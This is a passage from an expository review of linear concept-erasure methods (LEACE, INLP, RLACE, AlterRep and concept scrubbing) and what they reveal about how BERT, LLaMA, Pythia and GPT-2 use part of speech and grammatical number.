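Jiang argues that erasure shows whether a model can work without certain directions, but not where the computation happens. The layer where a probe does best also doesn't predict where erasure will hurt most. In Jiang's version of Pythia-160M, a probe predicted bracket depth best at layer 11, but deleting the probe's direction did the most harm at layer 7. The order is reversed for part of speech in BERT, where probes do best at earlier layers and LEACE does the most harm at layer 11.

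### Cleaning every layer in sequence

To stop later layers from restoring a property, *LEACE* introduced concept scrubbing, which erases the property at every layer:

1. Compute the first layer's input for a large sample of labelled text, and fit a LEACE eraser to it.
2. Apply the eraser to that input.
3. Run the layer on the edited input to get the input to the next layer.
4. Fit a new eraser to this input, and continue until the last layer.

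When all the erasers are switched on together, each edit changes the representations that later erasers receive. Fitting every eraser on the unedited model would be simpler, but the erasers may then no longer remove the right directions.

The example with nouns and verbs shows how this can fail. Suppose the second layer receives the first coordinate unchanged and the absolute value of the second. In the unedited model, the second layer's noun mean is (1, 0) and its verb mean is (−1, 2), so an eraser fitted to these representations deletes the direction (1, −1). But after the first layer is edited, the nouns are at (0, 0) and the verbs at (0, 2). Their means still differ by (1, 1) after (1, −1) is deleted, so a probe can still separate them. An eraser fitted after the first edit would instead delete the vertical direction and make the means equal.

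INLP is a poor fit for this procedure. *LEACE* argues that INLP's damage to unrelated information would build up until the model produced gibberish. Removing 360 directions from each of BERT's 12 layers would delete nearly half of the representation every time. The erasure might still be incomplete. When Jiang allowed INLP to remove up to 256 directions in pretrained models, it brought the probe down to chance in only 4 of 16 cases.

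INLP would also be slow. Twenty rounds in each of LLaMA 7B's 32 layers would mean training 640 probes, and work on each layer could start only after the previous one was finished. LEACE needs only averages and covariances at each layer. Storing the intermediate representations took up to 500 gigabytes in the published experiments. Recomputing them each time would save space, but the computation would grow with the square of the number of layers.

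### Results for LLaMA and Pythia

*LEACE* used concept scrubbing to erase part of speech from LLaMA and Pythia models of several sizes. These models predict the next token from the preceding ones, without masking. The experiment used about 4.2 million tokens to fit the erasers and another 4.2 million to test them. The text had no human annotations, so the program spaCy assigned the tags, presumably with some mistakes.

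The table gives each model's loss in bits per byte, which is the number of bits needed to encode one byte of text (roughly one English letter) using the model's predictions. Lower is better. The unigram baseline predicts each token from its overall frequency, ignoring context.

| Model | No erasure | Random | LEACE | SAL | Unigram |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 3.24 | 2.90 |
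| LLaMA 13B | 0.66 | 0.66 | 1.84 | 3.26 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 3.16 | 2.90 |
| Pythia 160M | 0.90 | 0.99 | 2.79 | 3.53 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.70 | 0.72 | 2.25 | 3.44 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.64 | 0.66 | 3.57 | 4.17 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 4.69 | 2.66 |

Scrubbing part of speech harms every model far more than random erasure does. For LLaMA 7B, LEACE adds 1.04 bits per byte to the loss, which makes a typical ten-letter stretch of text about 1,350 times less probable. The model loses 47% of its advantage over the unigram baseline but still beats it, so it still benefits from context. SAL makes every model worse than the baseline.

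*LEACE* attributes SAL's larger effect to collateral damage and warns that using SAL alone would have overstated how much the models rely on part of speech. SAL raises LLaMA 7B's loss by 2.55 bits, about two and a half times as much as LEACE does. For Pythia 12B, the increase is 4.07 bits with SAL and 2.58 with LEACE.

This reading is convincing because both methods make part of speech linearly undecodable at every layer they edit, so SAL's extra harm can't come from more thorough linear erasure. But some of that extra harm may come from deleting part of the average representation, as with mean projection at BERT's last layer.

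### How much of LEACE's effect is due to part of speech

At least for Pythia, LEACE's figures must also include damage unrelated to missing part-of-speech information. Three of the four Pythia models do worse after LEACE than the unigram baseline, which reaches 2.66 bits per byte from token frequencies alone. Missing information therefore can't explain why Pythia 12B is 0.54 bits worse than this baseline and Pythia 6.9B is 0.91 bits worse. These gaps must arise because the frozen network handles the edited representations badly.

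That is only a lower bound on the damage. The LLaMA models stay below the baseline, so the same argument doesn't reveal such damage in them, though they may have some too.

Features correlated with part of speech are another possible source of loss. Function words such as "the" are much more frequent than most nouns, and punctuation marks the ends of clauses and sentences. Removing the differences between the mean representations of each tag therefore also removes some information about frequency and sentence boundaries, which a model could use even if it had no concept of part of speech.

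Damage can also compound over layers, because each layer computes its output from an edited input and later layers build on that output. In the LLaMA models, which have 32, 40 and 60 layers, LEACE's effect grows with depth, from 1.04 to 1.18 to 1.34 bits. This fits compounding damage, but larger models may also rely more on part of speech. The Pythia models, with 12, 24, 32 and 36 layers, show no steady trend, with increases of 1.89, 1.55, 2.93 and 2.58 bits.

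As in the BERT tests, the random control matches the rank but probably deletes less of the representation's squared length, only around 0.4% for LLaMA 7B. The control also deletes the same random subspace at every layer for a given batch of text, while scrubbing fits a new subspace at each layer. A control that scrubbed arbitrary word classes layer by layer would include much of the compounding damage without targeting syntax.

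The figures might also understate how much the models rely on part of speech. In LLaMA and Pythia, each layer reads a normalised copy of a running total and adds its output to that total. *LEACE* describes editing each layer's input just after normalisation. If the edits affect only the copy, the total can still carry part-of-speech information to the final prediction step.

The results are good evidence that these models depend heavily on the directions that encode part of speech, but they do not show how many of the lost bits are due to part of speech itself. *LEACE* acknowledges that concept scrubbing needs more validation and calls for tests on much narrower concepts to check whether the model's behaviour changes as expected.

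### Scrubbing narrower syntax, and the lack of tests on newer models

*Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization* comes closest to such a test. The study applied concept scrubbing to small models with three encoder and three decoder layers. The models were trained from scratch to translate English into Japanese or to turn sentences into logical forms. In the training sentences, phrases such as "on the table" modified only direct objects. The models then had to handle such phrases in other positions, as in "gave the girl in the room a hat".

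The full models got about half of these sentences right, but each contained a subnetwork (a subset of its weights) that got 91% right. Scrubbing all phrase boundaries reduced the subnetworks' accuracy to almost zero for both translation and logical forms. Scrubbing all dependency labels did so only for logical forms.

The study then erased only the phrase boundaries involved when a phrase modifies an indirect object. If the subnetworks had solved the task by syntactic rules alone, their accuracy should also have fallen to zero. It fell by much less, so the study concludes that they partly rely on a non-syntactic method. Because scrubbing is linear, the subnetworks may instead have used nonlinear traces of the same boundaries.

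The study also tested whether erasing syntax damaged other information, by checking whether a linear classifier could still translate the content words one by one from the encoder's output. For the translation subnetwork, the share of sentences with every content word right fell from 87.9% to 83.8% after erasing phrase boundaries and rose slightly to 89.3% after erasing dependency labels. Most information about word meaning evidently survived. But because the test used a newly fitted classifier, it doesn't measure how well the frozen decoder could use the edited representations.

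No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have used LEACE to erase part of speech or dependency labels from a newer pretrained language model. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues used only the last layer of BERT. *Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning* applied LEACE layer by layer, also in BERT, but erased negation, sentiment and entailment. It measured how much closer the representations of paired contrasting sentences became, not the effect on word prediction. Of the four layers with published figures, the effect was largest at layer 11 for negation and at layer 9 for sentiment and entailment.

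*The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* (2026) used LEACE to erase text content, rather than syntax, from two newer speech models, Ultravox and Qwen2-Audio. The result depended heavily on how the study defined text content. On a sentiment task, Ultravox scored 63.8% after LEACE erased character sequences but 19.4% after it erased character counts. The choice of part-of-speech tag set might matter in the same way.

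Research on syntax in newer models mostly uses other methods. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) switched off the 1% of units that responded most to a syntactic phenomenon, which lowered accuracy on grammaticality judgements by up to 21% in Gemma and 13% in Mistral. Two other studies use sparse autoencoders, which split a representation into many features that are mostly inactive. *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts* (2025) changed single features in Llama-3-8B to test their effect on grammatical choices such as "was" versus "were". *Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space* (2026) trained probes on such features and found that part of speech became slightly harder to predict in the last few layers. None of these methods is designed to make a property linearly undecodable, so their results can't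 confirm or correct the figures from concept scrubbing.

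## Erasing grammatical number: a property with two values

Grammatical number is a useful contrast to part of speech and dependency labels because an exact linear eraser needs to remove only one dimension and the effect on behaviour is easier to interpret. A researcher can mask the verb in "the boy with the keys opens the door" and check whether BERT gives "opens" a higher probability than "open". Any damage to the representations can make word prediction worse, but the choice between these two forms depends almost entirely on the subject's number.

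### What erasure should do to agreement

In *Verb Conjugation in Transformers Is Determined by Linear Encodings of Subject Number*, Hao and Linzen (2023) expect BERT's accuracy to fall from nearly 100% to about 50% if an edit removes number, because the model then has to guess. If the edit swaps singular and plural, they expect accuracy to fall to about 0%.

The 50% figure applies only if singular and plural subjects are equally common. Without information about number, BERT would probably choose the same form every time. Canby and colleagues used Wikipedia sentences in which 69.8% of subjects are singular, and BERT chose the right form 98.62% of the time. If it always chose the singular, its accuracy would fall by only about 29 percentage points, to 69.8%. On natural text, perfect erasure can therefore look only partly successful.

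### INLP at the noun and at the verb

Lasri and colleagues tested INLP on sentences from the same collection. In each run they edited one layer of BERT at one position, either the subject noun or the masked verb. The table shows how many directions INLP deleted and how many points of agreement accuracy BERT lost.

| Layer | Directions, noun | Loss, noun | Directions, masked verb | Loss, masked verb |
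|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51 | 32 | 13 | 1 |
| 3 | 70 | 29 | 26 | 1 |
| 6 | 48 | 22 | 21 | 1 |
| 8 | 64 | 4 | 24 | 0 |
| 9 | 39 | 0 | 22 | 9 |
| 10 | 22 | 0 | 22 | 29 |
| 11 | 39 | 0 | 26 | 33 |
| 12 | 26 | 0 | 33 | 23 |

In the early layers, erasing number at the noun lowers BERT's accuracy about as much as always choosing the singular would. Deleting the same number of random directions there lowers it by at most one point. Erasing number at the noun no longer has an effect by layer 9, where erasing it at the masked verb starts to lower accuracy. Lasri and colleagues conclude that BERT passes number from the noun to the verb between layers 3 and 8.

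Most of the information about the noun's number reaches the verb's position through other words. Accuracy fell by about 10 points when the verb's position could not attend to the noun, and by up to 40 points when no token could.

INLP deleted between 13 and 70 directions in these layers, so it may have removed information other than number. Lasri and colleagues tested for this with a better control than the random one. They deleted the directions for verbs at the noun, and the directions for nouns at the masked verb. Neither swap hurt BERT. The swapped directions also came from classifiers trained to detect number, so deleting a few dozen directions of this kind is not harmful in itself.

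The swap also shows that researchers need to fit an eraser to the kind of token they will edit. When Lasri and colleagues fitted INLP to nouns and verbs together, erasing number at the noun hurt agreement, but erasing it at the masked verb had little effect. Someone who tried only this eraser at the verb would have wrongly concluded that BERT doesn't use number there.

### Reversing a property instead of removing it

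Erasure and collateral damage both make predictions worse, whereas reversing a property should change them in a specific direction. Ravfogel, Prasad and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations*, introduced a method for this called AlterRep, which builds on INLP:

1. Run INLP and keep the directions of its classifiers, which are at right angles to one another.
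2. Split the representation into its components along these directions and a remainder.
3. Flip the sign of every component that is on the wrong side for the desired value.
4. Multiply the components by a positive number α and add the remainder back.

Setting α = 0 would give INLP's erased vector, while α = 1 turns each flipped component into its mirror image. Ravfogel and colleagues used eight directions and α = 4, which pushes the vector well past the mirror image.

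One experiment changed whether BERT represents a word as being inside a relative clause. In "the skater the officers love ___ happy", the missing verb is outside the clause and agrees with "skater". If BERT uses clause boundaries as English grammar requires, representing the verb as inside the clause should make "are" more likely, because the verb would then agree with "officers".

This happened in the middle layers of BERT-base. Moving the verb inside the clause raised the probability of the wrong form by up to 14 points, at layer 7. Moving it further outside lowered that probability, which started at only 8%, by up to 2 points. In sentences BERT had originally got wrong, the reduction reached 16 points.

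Collateral damage is a poor explanation for these results because it would be unlikely to correct BERT's mistakes. It should also have caused errors in sentences that have no relative clause, or whose two nouns have the same number, but Ravfogel and colleagues found no significant change on those sentences. They had also fitted INLP to past-tense sentences to keep information about verb agreement out of the directions it found.

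Hao and Linzen applied a similar edit to subject number itself, replacing each component along eight INLP directions with −4 times its value. Editing every token at layer 8 lowered BERT's accuracy in choosing the right verb form from 91.7% to 15.4%. Editing only the subject at that layer lowered it to 57.5%.

The difference depends on how many words show the subject's number. In "the author that the teachers admire is happy", only "author" shows it, apart from the verb BERT has to predict. Editing the subject alone in layers 0 to 6 brought accuracy close to zero for such sentences. In "the author that admires the teachers is happy", "admires" also shows that the subject is singular, and editing the subject alone had no effect. Erasing number from only one token could fail for the same reason.

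In layers 10 to 12, directions fitted to the subject had no effect, but directions fitted to the masked verb reduced accuracy at layer 12 to 7.6%. This agrees with what Lasri and colleagues found by deletion.

Hao and Linzen also checked for side effects by editing words other than nouns and verbs. BERT predicted these words as well as before, whereas reversing eight random directions raised perplexity by a factor of 53. Part of this difference may arise because these words have almost no component along the number directions, so multiplying that component by −4 changes very little.

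### Scoring removal against reversal

Canby and colleagues compared removal and reversal. They edited the representation of the masked verb, then used validation probes to score completeness for the subject's number and selectivity for the number of a distracting noun, such as "keys" in "the boy with the keys". The table gives the scores at BERT's last layer, using the setting for each method that gave the highest harmonic mean of the two.

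| Method | Aim | Completeness | Selectivity | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INLP, rank 8 | Remove | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE, rank 33 | Remove | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |
| AlterRep | Reverse | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM | Reverse | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| PGD | Reverse | 0.73 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| AutoAttack | Reverse | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.51 |

The last three methods are gradient attacks. They train a small neural network to detect number, then adjust the representation until the network detects the opposite number. The gradient attacks did best in layers 1 to 9, and AlterRep did best in layers 10 to 12. INLP and RLACE came last in nearly every layer. Canby and colleagues conclude that removing information may not be an effective way to find out what a model uses.

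AlterRep's perfect completeness is close to guaranteed. Ravfogel and colleagues proved that all of INLP's classifiers assign the edited vector to the opposite class, and a validation probe trained on the same task will probably do the same if the edit moves the vector far enough. AlterRep also reduced BERT's agreement accuracy to almost zero at most settings, which is better evidence because nothing in the method guarantees it.

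(The best setting was α = 0.1. In the original formula, this would shrink the number components to a tenth of their size, leaving the vector close to INLP's erased one. A jump in completeness from 0.33 to 1.00 would then be hard to explain. The formula in the appendix differs from the original, so its α is probably on another scale.)

Canby and colleagues also report that methods with higher scores change BERT's behaviour more. But a perfect reversal should reduce BERT's accuracy from 98.62% to nearly zero, while a perfect removal lowers it by only 29 points if BERT defaults to the singular. Some of this correlation would therefore appear even if both kinds of edit worked perfectly.

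The selectivity scores depend on a weaker probe. It identified the distracting noun's number with 88.4% accuracy, but always guessing "singular" would be right for 81.5% of these nouns in the test set.

### Why RLACE looks incomplete

In the paper that introduced it, RLACE reduced gender probes to chance accuracy by removing one dimension. Completeness measures something different, so RLACE's score of 0.30 for number does not contradict that result.

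When the aim is removal, a perfect score requires the validation probe to give singular and plural a probability of 50% each. If p is the probability of singular, completeness is

1 − 2|p − ½|,

averaged over all tokens. RLACE's score means that the probe was, on average, 85% sure of one number or the other. The score does not depend on whether the probe was right. If it had called every erased vector singular with 85% confidence, its answers would have contained no information about number, and RLACE would still have scored 0.30. Even a probe that always gave singular its true share of 69.8% would produce a score of only 0.60.

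Canby and colleagues also did not refit their probes after erasure, and the earlier four-point example shows how much this can matter. The representation is (X₁, X₁ + Z), where Z now stands for number. A probe trained before erasure can find Z by subtracting the first coordinate from the second. Suppose this probe gives its answer a probability close to 1 for every original vector.

| Eraser | Old probe's result | Completeness | R² for a new probe |
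|---|---|---|---|
| INLP, one round | 0 (undecided) | 1 | 0.2 |
| Mean projection, exact rank-1 RLACE | −X₁ (certain, but right half the time) | about 0 | 0 |
| LEACE | 0 (undecided) | 1 | 0 |

RLACE erases number perfectly here but gets the worst possible completeness score. One round of INLP gets a perfect score, although a new probe can still detect number. Completeness is therefore a poor measure of whether number is still linearly decodable. It is more relevant to whether a frozen component trained on ordinary vectors would still respond as if it detected number.

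The main results also use neural networks as validation probes, although RLACE removes only linear information. With linear probes, both INLP and RLACE had higher completeness and lower selectivity, but the methods ranked in the same order. The nonlinear probes may explain why RLACE did best at rank 33 instead of rank 1, since deleting more dimensions can also remove some nonlinear information.

Canby and colleagues did not test LEACE, which might score better. Suppose the old probe is a linear regression with weights β, fitted to the same data as LEACE. The two-class formula for LEACE gives

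βᵀr(x) = βᵀx − βᵀc · βᵀ(x − μ) / βᵀc = βᵀμ,

which is the same for every token. The old regression would therefore always predict the average label, whereas after mean projection its predictions could still vary. This may not hold for neural networks trained on different sentences, but it would be an easy experiment to run.

### Whether a noun can have no number

Canby and colleagues explain the low scores differently. Reversing the number of "boy" gives "boys", which occurs in real text, but English has no version of the noun without number. No sentence produces a vector like the erased one, so probes trained on real sentences may give unpredictable results on it. Canby and colleagues regard this as a problem with removal itself rather than with INLP or RLACE.

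If this is right, it is also a reason to distrust the completeness scores. In amnesic probing too, the rest of BERT receives these unfamiliar vectors and may make mistakes for that reason alone. But AlterRep's vectors can be just as unnatural. With α = 4, a flipped component is four times its original size, and the vectors of real plural nouns are unlikely to have a component that large.

Lasri's results also suggest that unfamiliar vectors are not the main cause of BERT's errors. Deleting the directions that encode number in verbs from a noun's vector also produces an unfamiliar vector, but it did not increase BERT's errors.

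*Naturalistic Causal Probing for Morpho-Syntax* (2022) avoids artificial vectors by rewriting the sentence. It changes a noun's number or gender, along with the words that depend on it, and runs the model on the new text. The new sentence may have an odd meaning, but its representations come from real input. This method can reverse a noun's number but can't erase it, because no rewriting can produce a noun without number.

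*MUtE* instead treats the erased vector as the point to which a representation and its counterfactual versions all map. The vector for "boy" without number would then be whatever the vectors for "boy" and "boys" both map to, and no actual sentence would have to produce it. The paper tests this idea on gender, race and religion, but not on number.

### LEACE and number in GPT-2 and Llama 2

*A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing* also avoids the problem of the missing noun. It uses LEACE to find a single direction for the grammatical number of the next verb in GPT-2 Large and Llama 2. To erase number, it replaces each vector's component along this direction with components from randomly chosen contexts, then averages the resulting word probabilities. Each new vector has a realistic number component that is unrelated to the sentence.

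This removed 78% of the information about number from GPT-2's word probabilities and 76% from Llama's, and left other information about the next word almost entirely intact. Accuracy fell for plural verbs, as one would expect if the models default to the more common singular. When the replacement components came only from singular contexts or only from plural ones, both models chose the matching verb form almost as reliably as they had originally chosen the correct one.

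LEACE's guarantee does not cover a model's word probabilities, so the remaining 22–24% does not contradict it. The study could not determine whether the models encode part of grammatical number nonlinearly or whether correlated features led LEACE to a slightly wrong direction.

### Erasing the answer itself

Erasing number clearly changes behaviour, but in the inference study by Rozanova and colleagues, one RoBERTa model remained almost as accurate after INLP had erased the correct answer. The table gives all five models' results on this test, in percent. HELP is a dataset used for additional training.

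| Model | Probe for the answer, before | Probe, after | Model's accuracy, before | Model's accuracy, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa with HELP | 78.1 | 40.6 | 79.8 | 78.2 |
| RoBERTa, double fine-tuning | 82.8 | 57.9 | 80.2 | 63.7 |
| RoBERTa | 73.6 | 58.3 | 57.4 | 57.5 |
| BERT with HELP | 47.1 | 47.4 | 45.9 | 45.9 |
| BERT | 42.4 | 42.2 | 49.4 | 49.4 |

Four of the five models lost less than two points, but this is weaker evidence against amnesic probing than it seems. In both BERT models, INLP lowered probe accuracy by at most 0.2 points, so it had apparently found almost nothing to remove. In plain RoBERTa, the probe was still right 58% of the time after INLP. RoBERTa with HELP is the only model in which probe accuracy fell sharply while behaviour barely changed.

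Rozanova and colleagues propose the opposite test, mnestic probing, which keeps only INLP's directions and deletes everything else. If these directions contain the information the model uses, accuracy should recover when only a few are kept. It did so with the directions for the answer, for the combination of the two features that determine the answer, and for one of those features alone, the relation between the swapped words. With the directions for the other feature, whether the context allows a more general word, accuracy did not rise much faster than with random directions.

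The random control shows how redundant these representations are. Keeping as few as three random directions sometimes restored the model's full accuracy, though other draws did much worse. This redundancy may explain why deleting a few directions had so little effect. It also means researchers need to compare mnestic results with many random draws. Rozanova and colleagues add that accuracy eventually recovers as more directions are added back, regardless of which ones, and that INLP's directions may also contain correlated features.

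Amnesic probing tests whether a set of directions is necessary for the model's task, and mnestic probing tests whether it is sufficient. *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing* includes a similar test of sufficiency for number. It kept the component along LEACE's direction and drew the rest of the vector from random contexts, which preserved 52% of the information about number in GPT-2 Large and 55% in Llama 2.
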